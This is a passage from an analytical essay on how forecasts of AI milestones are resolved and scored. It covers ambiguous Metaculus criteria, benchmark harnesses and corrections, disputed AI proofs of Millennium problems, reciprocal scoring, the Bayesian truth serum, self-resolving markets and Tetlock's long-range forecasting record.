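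A more likely problem is that nobody is trying to reach the milestone. Metaculus ran two questions on the highest *Montezuma's Revenge* score by a machine learning model without built-in knowledge of the game. One, *What will the highest score be, on Atari 2600 Montezuma's Revenge*, resolved at about 43,800 points for January 2022. The record was the same thirteen months later, according to the other, *What will the highest score of any ML model* (2021), for which the crowd's median forecast had been 1.08 million. Researchers had probably lost interest in the game once specialised programs could play it well.

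General-purpose models now seem close to being able to play through *Montezuma's Revenge*. In September 2026 an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's flagship model, play through the 3D puzzle game *Portal*. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* puts the cost at $571. The software paused the game while the model was thinking and gave it the player's position as well as screenshots, so a similar run on *Montezuma's Revenge* would fail the requirement to learn from the screen alone. A model that has read walkthroughs of the game might also not count as "learning" it.

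If a valid attempt would cost hundreds of dollars, it is surprising that a question with about 1,700 forecasters is still open for lack of one. Someone may have tried and failed without publishing the result. But the evidence better fits doubts about who will run the tests and how strictly Metaculus will judge them than doubts about AI. A newspaper that reports the median as the date when AI will become "weakly general" is therefore partly reporting a forecast of when someone will run the tests and Metaculus will accept the result.

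### Other Turing-test questions and bets

Metaculus's question on general AI has a much harder Turing test than its question on weakly general AI. It also requires high scores on tests of knowledge and programming, and a robot that can assemble a complicated model car. But it leaves out the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, so a system could in principle count as general before any system counted as weakly general.

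The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor wrote down their procedure in even more detail. In 2002 Kurzweil bet that a machine would pass a Turing test by the end of 2029, with $20,000 going to the winner's chosen charity.

| Question or bet | Length of conversation | Who judges | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Not stated | Not stated | A performance that would win the Loebner silver medal |
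| General AI | Two hours, with images and audio | People told to try to expose the machine | "Reliably" passing |
| Kurzweil–Kapor | Two hours with each candidate | Three people | Fooling at least two judges, and ranking as at least as human as two of three real people |

GPT-4.5's 73% result might meet the criteria in the first row, but it is almost no evidence about the other two, because judges have far more opportunities to identify a machine in two hours than in five minutes.

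The Kurzweil–Kapor rules are the least open to dispute, but three judges are a very small sample. A machine with an independent 40% chance of fooling each judge would fool at least two of them 35% of the time. Over three attempts with new judges each time, it would have a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. The ranking requirement makes a lucky pass less likely, but it depends on the same three judges.

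Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* uses Metaculus's criteria for general AI and will resolve the same way. Its expected date is 2036, compared with Metaculus's 2032 or 2033. The two forecasts may still agree, because Manifold's figure is an average and Metaculus's is a median, and a small chance of a date late in the century moves an average much more than a median.

Some traders doubt that even the harder criteria are hard enough. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak* gives a 76% chance that the market's creator won't feel comfortable using the term AGI for the system that meets Metaculus' criteria. That number means little, because only a handful of people have traded in the market and its resolution depends on one person's feelings.

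Other bets relax the single-system rule. Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI hype, has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, on whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. They allow some tailoring for each task but not ten completely separate systems, and a panel of judges will decide. If Marcus loses, he will give $2,000 to charity; if Brundage loses, he will give $20,000. At these stakes, Brundage needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. Marcus warns that the odds reflect only Brundage's confidence, so they can't be read as Marcus's own estimate.

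Traders on Manifold have found similar gaps in a question about whether AI will play computer games as well as an "amateur human". One trader asks whether that means a random seven-year-old or an adult with thousands of hours of practice. Another asks whether the software that connects the AI to the game could include an aimbot, a program that aims weapons automatically.

### Benchmarks that change

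The software around a model, called a harness, can also change benchmark scores a lot. It passes the test to the model, returns the model's answers and may manage the information the model keeps between steps.

ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* explains the scoring. For each level, the score is

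(human actions / AI actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second-best of ten first-time players. An AI system that needs ten times as many actions as that person gets 1%, even if it completes the level. At the launch, every leading model scored below 1% overall.

On 3 September 2026 the foundation published two results for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. If Astra completed every level with equal efficiency, 62.7% would mean it used about 26% more actions than the human reference player. The foundation treats 62.7% as the score to compare with those of other models.

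A question about "the highest ARC-AGI-3 score by any AI system" could resolve to either of two scores, depending on whether the resolver accepts OpenAI's memory features. A forecaster who gave a 10% chance to a score above 90% by the end of 2026 would get a Brier score of 0.81 if the resolver accepted them and 0.01 if not.

Suspicion of harnesses is reasonable. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-made harness and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The harness in effect contained a solution to the first game. A built-in solution doesn't seem to explain Astra's 99.9%, because the foundation used unpublished games and OpenAI's features were not made for a particular game.

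The disagreement matters less for broader claims. François Chollet, who created the ARC tests, said in the spring that any rapid improvement would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. A rise from below 1% to 62.7% in under six months is rapid, but the foundation says it isn't claiming that Astra has reached AGI.

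Corrections to a benchmark can also affect a forecast. Epoch AI published a new version of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in June 2026 to address errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. In September Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected tier.

Anyone who forecast FrontierMath scores in 2025 was forecasting results on the old version. If the errors had made the official answer wrong in half of the affected problems, which Epoch AI doesn't claim, a perfect mathematician could have scored only 79%. A forecast that no system would reach 90% could then have been right about the old version for reasons unrelated to AI, and wrong about the new one. The corrected version is clearly a better measure of AI, but a resolver needs a rule for which version counts, preferably set before anyone knows the scores.

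The same problem affects an already scored forecast about SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software faults. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 59.4% of the audited tasks had faulty checks that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark.

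A programmer whose correct solutions failed all of those checks would score at most 84%. Models could exceed that limit, because some correct solutions might still pass and OpenAI found that leading models had seen some of the tasks during training. Even so, faults in the test may partly explain why the best score at the end of 2025 was about 10 points below what forecasters had expected. Epoch AI now rates the benchmark "Flawed".

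This makes the forecasters' Brier scores weaker evidence of how well they understood AI, though it doesn't make the scores wrong under the rules the forecasters accepted.

### The Navier–Stokes claim

On 8 September 2026, OpenAI said that its AI had solved one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the problem is to determine whether a smooth flow always stays smooth or can reach infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that a smooth flow can stop being smooth, along with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

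Quanta Magazine's headline the same day, *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026), presented the problem as solved. Two weeks later, NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) reported that mathematicians believed the proof was technically correct but found the 166-page manuscript very hard to learn from.

The Lean check makes a gap in the argument unlikely. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches the official problem, but that is much less work than reading the whole proof. The official problem lists four statements, A to D, and a proof of any one is enough. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem*, OpenAI claims to have proved C and D. These allow a smooth outside force to act on the fluid, so the proof can meet the official criteria without showing that solutions can break down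 when there is no such force.

Infobae's *Instituto Clay valorará si la solución al problema de Navier-Stokes depende* (2026) sets out the Clay Institute's rules for judging a solution. A suitable journal must publish it, at least two years must then pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it. If the institute thinks the solution deserves detailed consideration, it appoints a committee of at least three people, including two experts on the problem. The institute can still decide to award nothing.

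The Poincaré conjecture is the only Millennium problem for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has awarded a prize. Grigori Perelman posted his proof online in 2002, and the institute awarded the prize in 2010 (Naru News, *What are the Millennium Prize Problems*, 2026).

These rules matter for forecasts with deadlines. Benjamin Todd, the LEAP panelist, gave a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by December 2027. His score depends on which event the resolver uses:

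| What settles the question | Earliest possible date | Answer for "by December 2027" | Brier score for 7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's announcement | September 2026 | Yes | 0.86 |
| Experts confirm the proof | Within the deadline, if checking goes well | Probably yes | 0.86 if yes |
| The Clay Institute awards the prize | Late 2028 | No | 0.005 |

Even if a journal had published the proof on the day of the announcement, two years would not have passed by December 2027. A resolver who waited for the prize would therefore have to answer no, even if every mathematician accepted the proof. Mint also reports that OpenAI won't try to win the prize, so it might never be awarded for this proof.

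No forecasting platform seems to have announced how it will treat the claim. The second row is closest to what most forecasters probably meant, but it requires somebody to decide how many experts are enough.

Another dispute is about who deserves the credit. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for almost a year with help from Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) summarises their account, which includes a breakthrough on 15 August. OpenAI says that it launched its own agents after hearing rumours on 1 September that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and that the agents found the proof in about 88 hours.

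Buckmaster's team had drafts in its sessions with OpenAI's coding tool, and he asked whether the company had trained its model on those sessions. OpenAI told him that the model did not look up user data, but according to Buckmaster, it did not answer his follow-up question about training. If the drafts did influence the model, a forecasting question about AI solving the problem "without human help" would be hard to settle.

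The credit dispute matters less for LEAP's question, which also covers cases where AI "substantially" assists, so work by either team would probably count. The broad wording helps here, although "substantially" could be hard to apply in a case where AI did less.

Clay's rules also allow it to include earlier researchers in an award if a solution depends crucially on their published ideas. In a blog post, theHigherGeometer (2026) imagines the institute giving the whole prize to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, whose research programme led to the result, because it couldn't give the prize to an AI. This is speculation, but if it happened, a forecaster who correctly predicted that an AI would solve the problem could still be wrong about the prize.

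A second claim followed on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers (Clay Mathematics Institute, *Millennium Prize Problems Update*, 2026). Zvi's *AI #196* credits the proof to Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude, and reports that Anthropic has since used Claude to cut the Lean version from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. The day after the announcement, Naru News described both claims as still being checked.

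The second claim makes any question about AI solving "a" Millennium problem more likely to resolve yes, since only one proof has to hold. It also means that mathematicians could consider two famous problems solved in 2027 while neither counts as solved under a question tied to the prize.

### AI 2027's grades

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might overtake people by late 2027. One co-author, Scott Alexander, also graded the 2016 survey of AI researchers. The team later graded its own predictions for 2025 and, according to jdinkla's overview of AGI forecasts, found that AI had progressed at 65% of the predicted pace.

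At that pace, an event that the scenario places 12 months out would take about 18 and a half. The pace figure is easy to understand, but it doesn't measure calibration. The scenario describes one sequence of events without giving a probability for each, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for it.

A single figure for pace also requires several choices. Suppose the scenario has a quantity doubling from 40 to 80 in a year, and it reaches only 70 by the end of the year. It has risen by 30 of the expected 40 points, so the pace is 75%. But if the scenario assumed steady exponential growth, the quantity should have reached 70 about 9.7 months into the 12, so the pace is 81%. The grader also has to decide how much weight to give a benchmark compared with company revenue, and how to treat a prediction that agents will be "unreliable", which has no pace.

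Faulty benchmarks make forecasts harder to judge. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025. OpenAI later found faults in the benchmark that might have kept even a very good programmer below 85%. The missed prediction is therefore weaker evidence about the speed of AI progress than the forecasters could have known when they made it.

A pace below 100% also doesn't prove that the authors were overconfident. The overview gives their original median date for AGI as 2028, a year later than in their scenario. The most likely date can fall well before the median when there is a long tail of later possibilities. In the scenario, a company announces AGI in July 2027, 27 months after publication. If AGI arrived in July 2028, in line with the median, it would take 39 months, which is 69% of the scenario's pace. The team found a pace close to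 this, 65%, but that figure covers the first few months of the scenario and may not hold for the rest. According to the same overview, the median has since moved to 2029.

Self-grading creates a conflict of interest, because the authors choose which sentences count as predictions and how generously to read them. A result of 65% is not flattering, which is some reason to trust it. But a grader can gain credibility by being strict about small predictions while leaving a vague, important one unscored.

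An outside grader has to make similar choices. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that people "may see" AI agents join the workforce in 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger counts this prediction as a miss. The Brier score for a miss is 0.25 if "may" means a 50% probability, but 1 if the grader treats the prediction as a certainty. Companies did use agents in 2025, so the verdict also depends on how much work an agent must do to count as having joined the workforce. If two graders separately scored the same list of *AI 2027* predictions, their results could show how much the 65% depends on who does the grading.

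## Scoring forecasts without waiting for the outcome

Several methods score each forecast against other people's answers rather than the outcome. Forecasters can then receive scores within days, even on questions that nobody will ever settle.

People may say what they expect others to say instead of what they believe. John Maynard Keynes compared investors to entrants in a beauty contest who pick the faces they think other entrants will pick. These methods are meant to give honest answers the best scores, but each relies on assumptions that may not hold for AI.

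### Proxy scoring

Proxy scoring, which Witkowski and colleagues proposed in 2017, replaces the outcome in the Brier score with a stand-in that is available today, such as the average forecast of a trusted group. If p is the forecast and r is the stand-in, the penalty is (p − r)². A forecaster who gives AGI by 2040 a 40% chance when the group's average is 30% gets a penalty of 0.01.

Before a forecaster knows the group's forecast r, she expects it to have some average m and variance v. If she reports p, her expected penalty is (p − m)² + v, which is smallest when p = m. Her report is then honest only if m equals her own probability. If she believes 40% but expects the group to say 30%, she minimizes her expected penalty by reporting 30%.

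When the condition holds, the stand-in is less noisy than the event's outcome. The outcome of an event with a 30% chance has a variance of 0.21, while a group average with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points has a variance of 0.01. The scorer therefore needs fewer questions to tell careful forecasters from careless ones.

### Reciprocal scoring

*Reciprocal Scoring*, a 2021 preprint by Karger, Monrad and colleagues, adds rules for choosing the forecasters each person is scored against. The organiser recruits forecasters with strong track records, divides them into two teams that can't communicate with each other, and asks each person to predict the other team's median forecast. The smaller the squared distance between the prediction and that median, the larger the person's prize.

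To explain why a forecaster would report what she believes, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* relies on the same idea as the defence of UMA's votes, that the most accurate answer is the natural one to coordinate on. But forecasters could coordinate on other answers too. Karger and colleagues imagine Anna, Bob and Charlie forecasting how many people pandemics will kill over the next century. They could all say zero without any effort, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. If the prize depends only on agreement, then once all three give the same answer, none of them gains by being the only one to change it.

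The lazy answers stop being stable if Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work and each expects careful work to lead everyone to the same answer. This is the main reason to choose people with good records.

The preprint also has a model in which forecasters care about the truth as well as the prize. If T is a forecaster's best estimate of the truth, M is her estimate of what the others will say, and α and π are the weights she puts on truth and prize, her best forecast is

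(αT + πM) / (α + π)

The model assumes that everyone's information is unbiased and independent, so a forecaster's estimate of the true result (T) equals the forecast she expects from the other team (M), and she reports her honest view. But suppose she expects AI to score 80% on a benchmark and thinks the other team will say 60%. If the prize matters four times as much to her as the truth, she reports 64%. A larger prize makes her work harder in the model, but here it also moves her report further from what she believes.

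The same problem arises if she finds evidence that the other team may have missed. To address this, Karger and colleagues propose large teams that share information freely. If each of 50 opponents has an independent 10% chance of finding the same article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. This is less reassuring when everyone can see the evidence but most people misread it.

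### How reciprocal scoring compared with ordinary scoring

In June 2021 Karger and colleagues tested the method on ten questions whose answers became known on 30 June, less than four weeks later. The questions covered COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, the oil price, the US stock market, temperatures and earthquakes. After exclusions, the sample was 1,284 people recruited online.

The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups. They promised $100 to the five people closest to the true answers in one group, and to the five closest to a panel of 17 superforecasters in another. In the control group, five people won $100 by lottery. The table gives median errors in standard deviations, measured from the control group's average, so more negative numbers are better:

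| Group | People | Error of central forecast | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 |
| Ordinary scoring | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Reciprocal scoring | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 |

On the main measure, the groups with ordinary and reciprocal scoring did not differ significantly (p = 0.40), and both clearly beat the control group. On the second measure, the group with reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than the group with ordinary scoring (p = 0.03).

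The data are too imprecise to show that the two scoring methods performed equally well. The average gain over the control group was 0.18 for ordinary scoring and 0.12 for reciprocal scoring (the table gives medians). The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −0.07 to 0.19, so reciprocal scoring may have worked as well as ordinary scoring, or it may have lost the whole benefit of paying for accuracy.

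The reciprocal scoring group's worse result on the second measure may matter less than it seems. That measure adds up the squared distances between the true value and each of a person's five percentiles, so a person scores best by giving the same number five times. It rewards narrow ranges whether or not they reflect the person's actual uncertainty, and the people under ordinary scoring gave narrower ones. For new COVID-19 cases in India, their typical range was about 84,000 wide, compared with 132,000 under reciprocal scoring. Neither measure shows which group was better calibrated.

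People who could win by matching the superforecasters, under reciprocal scoring, were no better at it than people under ordinary scoring. On seven of the ten questions, the ordinary-scoring group's median forecast was closer to the superforecasters' median. This fits the hopeful view that people try to work out the answer under either rule. The two groups also spent similar amounts of time on the survey.

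But the superforecasters were competing for a prize based on the true answers, so participants under reciprocal scoring were predicting the forecasts of people with an incentive to be accurate. With a question about 2100, neither group expects the outcome to affect its prize, and the experiment did not test that situation.

In a second study, in August 2020, two teams of about a dozen proven forecasters predicted US deaths from COVID-19, first as things stood and then under 13 policies or bundles of policies, such as a mask mandate. Nobody can observe what would have happened under a policy the government didn't adopt, so Karger and colleagues based the prizes on how closely forecasts matched the other team's median.

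The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.83 for 2020. They agreed that combining masks with a three-week stay-at-home order would save the most lives. Later research matched some of this ranking, though several studies found weaker evidence for stay-at-home orders.

The forecasts without new policies can be checked directly, and they were too low. The combined median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths (285,000 in the preprint's appendix), but the country reported just under 379,000, which was between the forecasters' 75th and 95th percentiles. For 2021 the median was about 110,000, but the country had reported nearly 317,000 deaths by the end of September. The level of agreement between the teams did not indicate that either median would be too low.

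In an anonymous survey afterwards, 12 of 19 participants said they had always reported exactly what they believed. The other seven said they had sometimes reported something else, though the difference averaged only about 15%.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum, published in 2004, is designed for opinions. Each person picks an answer and also predicts what share of people will pick each answer. The score has two parts:

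ln(xₖ / ȳₖ) + Σ xⱼ ln(yⱼ / xⱼ)

Here k is the answer she picked, xⱼ is the share of people who picked answer j, yⱼ is the share she predicted, and ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions for k. The first part rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. The second part is zero if her predicted shares are exactly right and negative otherwise.

Suppose 100 researchers are asked whether AGI already exists, and 30 say yes. Those 30 predict that 40% of the group will say yes, and the other 70 predict 15%. The geometric mean of the predictions for "yes" is about 20%, so a "yes" answer scores ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.40. A "no" answer scores −0.09, because 70% chose it and the geometric mean of the predictions for it was 77%. Adding the second part of the score brings the totals to 0.38 for "yes" and −0.16 for "no".

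Forecasters can expect to score better by answering honestly because people reasonably treat their own opinion as weak evidence of what others think. Someone who believes AGI exists will expect that view to be more common than the rest of the group predicts, so she expects "yes" to score higher. The argument requires a large group whose members start from the same assumptions, update by Bayes' rule and expect one another to be honest. AI researchers who have argued about AGI for years are unlikely to start from the same assumptions.

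According to Karger and colleagues, a 2017 study found that the serum made answers to online surveys more honest. But a high score is not evidence that an answer is true. The 30 researchers would earn the same 0.38 if they all sincerely used a very loose definition of AGI. A platform could use the serum to pay a panel for sincere verdicts on a milestone, but not to find out whether the panel's forecasts were calibrated.

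### Markets that settle themselves

*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes a market that can pay forecasters without ever learning the outcome. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and enter their own. After each entry, the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then serves as the answer, and each earlier forecaster is paid according to how far she moved the market towards it.

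If she moves the forecast from a to b and the final forecast is r, she receives

r ln(b/a) + (1 − r) ln((1 − b)/(1 − a))

For example, someone who moves the forecast from 40% to 60% earns 0.16 if the final forecast is 70%, earns nothing if it is 50%, and loses 0.16 if it is 30%. If everyone repeats the first number, nobody earns anything because the forecast never moves, so the market doesn't reward this kind of empty agreement.

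A forecaster could still try to mislead the people who come after her. To prevent this, the organiser pays the last k forecasters a flat fee, so that at least k people report after anyone whose pay depends on the final forecast. If those later forecasters have enough information of their own, her influence on the final forecast fades. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is then an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if the others are honest.

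The number of later forecasters needed, k, depends on how much each person knows. Suppose everyone has an independent clue that points the right way 70% of the time. By the paper's formula, 45 later forecasters are enough to guarantee that, whatever a forecaster reports, she expects the final forecast to be within one percentage point of her honest belief. If the clues are right only 60% of the time, it takes 149.

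These numbers hold only if the clues are independent once the outcome is given. People who forecast AI mostly read the same company announcements and look at the same benchmark charts, so even a very large number of forecasters might not be enough. The theory also requires traders to be fully rational and share a starting point, and the market's designers call for experiments to test whether it works in practice.

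A little evidence comes from simpler self-resolving markets, which pay out at the closing price. In *Self-resolving information markets*, Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams (2018) ran ten pairs of markets with six people, three in each market. Traders estimated the share of black balls in an urn from a few random draws. One market in each pair paid according to the true share, and the other according to its own price when it closed at an unannounced time.

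The self-resolving markets were more accurate, with a mean squared error of 0.012 compared with 0.033 for the ordinary markets. Nearly all of that difference comes from one round, in which the ordinary market closed at 72% when the true share was 28%. Without that round, the errors are 0.013 and 0.014. Ahlstrom-Vij and Williams say the experiment was too small for statistical conclusions. A follow-up, *Self-resolving information markets* (Ahlstrom-Vij, 2020), reports that the average accuracy of the two kinds of market was "practically equivalent".

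Traders in the first experiment could find something to agree on unusually easily, because the draws were fair samples and the instructions described the price as the market's judgement of the true share. Forecasters of AGI have no equivalent of the fair samples.

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, casts doubt on self-resolving markets because their contracts have no value apart from what other traders will pay. It discusses a market that predicted 75% of scientific replication results correctly and that its organisers later settled at the final prices because the replications took too long. The traders had expected real outcomes to settle their bets, so this seemingly encouraging result does not test how well an AI market would work if organisers openly settled it by price from the start.

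### LEAP's scenario question

The first LEAP survey described three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours. In the "rapid" scenario, it writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops cures for cancer. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario as the best match for reality at the end of 2030.

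The average expert predicted 23% for "rapid" and 28% for "slow", which leaves 49% for "moderate". The Forecasting Research Institute first published these numbers as probabilities, writing that experts saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario.

Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A candidate who is forecast to win 55% of the vote might have a 90% chance of winning. Similarly, a panelist who expects 30% of the panel to choose "slow" would enter 30% whether she was barely confident in that number or almost certain of it.

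Bouchard then imagined someone who sees a 51% chance of an unmistakable leap in AI by 2030 and a 49% chance of no meaningful progress. If the leap happens, everyone will choose "rapid". Should this person answer 100%, the most likely result of the vote, or 51%?

The answer depends on how LEAP would score it. Under a squared-error rule she should give the average share she expects, which is 51%. If the penalty were the plain distance between her answer and the result, she should give 100%. The table compares her with two other panelists:

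| Belief about the vote | Most likely share for "rapid" | Average expected share | Chance that most choose "rapid" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% chance that everyone chooses "rapid", 49% that nobody does | 100% | 51% | 51% |
| Certain that 23% will choose it | 23% | 23% | 0% |
| Certain that 60% will choose it | 60% | 60% | 100% |

The published 23% could come from experts who think a "rapid" verdict has almost a one-in-four chance, or from experts who are sure the verdict won't be "rapid" but expect a minority to vote for it. If many panelists misread the question, as the blogger titotal suspects, the 23% mixes vote shares with probabilities, and nobody can separate them.

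A co-author of the LEAP report defended calling the numbers probabilities, as long as they were described as referring to the scenario that "best matches" reality. He argued that asking about the panel's verdict lets LEAP reward accuracy on a question that no outside fact can settle, and he cited proxy scoring and reciprocal scoring as precedents.

This defence is partly right. The average expected share is the probability that a panelist picked at random will choose "rapid". If the panel is sure to be unanimous, it is also the probability of a "rapid" verdict. But the precedents don't support the original wording, because under proxy scoring the scorer compares a forecaster's reported probability with other probabilities and never turns a predicted share of votes into a probability.

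By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed its report and forum post to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. This matches the question the experts were asked, but it is much less useful for estimating how likely rapid progress is.

Bouchard also thought the "slow" scenario was too fast to be the lowest option, since it includes household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. The author replied that "best matching" covers slower progress too, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already happened. If panelists disagree this much about the AI of 2025, their votes in 2030 will partly reflect how generously they read the descriptions. The institute planned monthly surveys only through 2028, so it will have to reconvene the panel for the vote.

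### A majority of panelists and one philosopher

LEAP's question on AGI avoids confusing shares with probabilities because a majority of panelists settles it. Bouchard's imaginary forecaster can simply answer 51%, and the median expert's 80% is the probability that a majority will agree before 2100, though not the probability of AGI itself.

When a majority decides the question, a small change in opinion can change the result. On a panel of 400, only 16 people need to change their minds to move support from 48% to 52%. The panel might reach a majority in a year when AI barely changed, perhaps because new members replaced more sceptical ones.

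Panelists also judge a question they have forecast. One vote among 400 will rarely matter, so an individual has little reason to vote dishonestly to improve her score. A more likely problem is that panelists who have said for years that AGI is decades away will be slow to recognise it. Publishing the split every year, as the proposed council of AI researchers could do, would help with this too.

The XPT's question about whether Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists depends on one person's judgment. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%. These forecasts can set an upper limit on the chance of AGI by 2030, which is the chance that he affirms it divided by the chance that he would affirm it if it existed. If forecasters think he would be at least 50% likely to affirm it if it existed, their implied chance of AGI is at most 2% for superforecasters and 18% for experts.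 If they think he would be only 10% likely to do so, the limits rise to 10% and 90%.

A single judge can die, refuse to comment or hold an unusual definition. A panel protects against these problems, and it can be far more reliable than its individual members. If each of 101 panelists has an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if they all base their verdicts on the same impressive demonstration, the panel is hardly more reliable than one person.

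### When everyone shares the same error

That weakness affects forecasts as well as verdicts. A forecaster's signed error is her forecast's difference from the group's median plus the median's difference from the truth. Reciprocal scores measure only the first difference. If everyone's forecast of COVID-19 deaths had been 100,000 higher, the squared distances between forecasts, and so the scores, would have been the same. The scores alone therefore can't reveal an error that everyone shares.

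The scores can rank the most accurate forecasters last. Suppose the other team's median for 2020 was 280,000 deaths. A forecaster who said 280,000 would have received a perfect score, while one who correctly said 379,000 would have been heavily penalized. In the XPT, superforecasters and experts both underestimated progress on the same AI benchmarks, so superforecasters could have scored well by matching the experts and still been badly wrong. Coherence tests wouldn't have detected the error either.

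The best defense of these methods is that the alternative is a survey with no reward for accuracy, because nobody can pay people today based on what happens in 2100. In the 2021 experiment, reciprocal scoring produced better forecasts than no reward. A forecaster who notices a common mistake also has some reason to correct it if she expects capable people on the other team to notice it too. Recruiting teams with different backgrounds should make shared errors less common.

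Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, accept much of the objection. They call scores given before the outcome is known a "silver standard" and would trust them only where they reduce noise or bias, or help to predict facts that someone can check. They suggest "shadowing", in which forecasters answer every long-run question twice, first predicting the outcome and then predicting the other team's median forecast. Forecasters get quick feedback on the second answer, and the organiser keeps the first to score once the outcome is known.

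This is a sensible way to use the scores, but it still depends on short-run questions. Someone has to show that people who predict other forecasters well also predict AI milestones well, and that this remains true over longer periods.

A first check could use existing forecasts from the XPT, which has 38 resolved questions. A researcher could measure how far each participant was from the other group's median in 2022 and compare that distance with the participant's accuracy. The AI questions need a separate analysis, because agreement could indicate accuracy in fields that change slowly but error in fields where the consensus lags behind. If most participants who were far from the median on AI benchmarks were on the side of the true answer, reciprocal scoring would have penalized them for differing in the right direction.

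This check can't show how people behave when their pay depends on agreement. To test that, researchers would have to repeat the 2021 experiment with AI questions that resolve in two to five years. They would pay the forecasters and the panel being predicted only for matching each other, and pay a control group based on the real outcomes. They should look at the direction of the errors as well as their size, since a shared bias appears as a median that is repeatedly too high or too low. They would also need to run the experiment in several different years, so that a single surprise doesn't decide the result.

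## Evidence from long-range forecasts in other fields

Experiments with AI questions that resolve in two to five years would still reveal little about forecasts for 2050. Some forecasts on other subjects are old enough to check over much longer periods. They can substitute for the missing long-range record on AI only if forecasting skill carries over from one subject to another, which RAND considers doubtful.

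### Nuclear weapons and borders

The best long-range record comes from Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose later tournaments identified the first superforecasters. In 1988 and 1997 he asked specialists in world politics how likely certain countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers within five, ten and 25 years, with at least one test explosion as proof. In 1997 he also asked whether certain borders would change. Thirteen people took part in 1988, including four experts on nuclear weapons. Thirty-four took part in 1997, including 11 experts on nuclear weapons and nine on border disputes.

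The last of the 25-year forecasts came due in 2022. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, compare their Brier scores with those of two simple rules:

| Forecaster or rule | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons: experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons: other specialists | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
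| Nuclear weapons: the average rate for every country | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons: 0% for every country | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders: experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: other specialists | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders: the average rate for every border | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| Borders: 0% for every border | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

The average-rate rule had an unfair advantage because it used the share of countries or borders that did change, which nobody could have known in advance. Both groups still beat it on 25-year forecasts. Expertise improved forecasts about nuclear weapons but not about borders.

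Both groups appeared well calibrated. The miscalibration penalty was 0.002 for the nuclear experts and 0.003 for the others, equivalent to typical gaps of about 4.5 and 5.5 percentage points between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The nuclear experts had a much larger advantage in discrimination, the ability to distinguish countries that would go nuclear from those that wouldn't. In their 25-year forecasts, they gave an average probability of 72% to countries that went nuclear and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other specialists.
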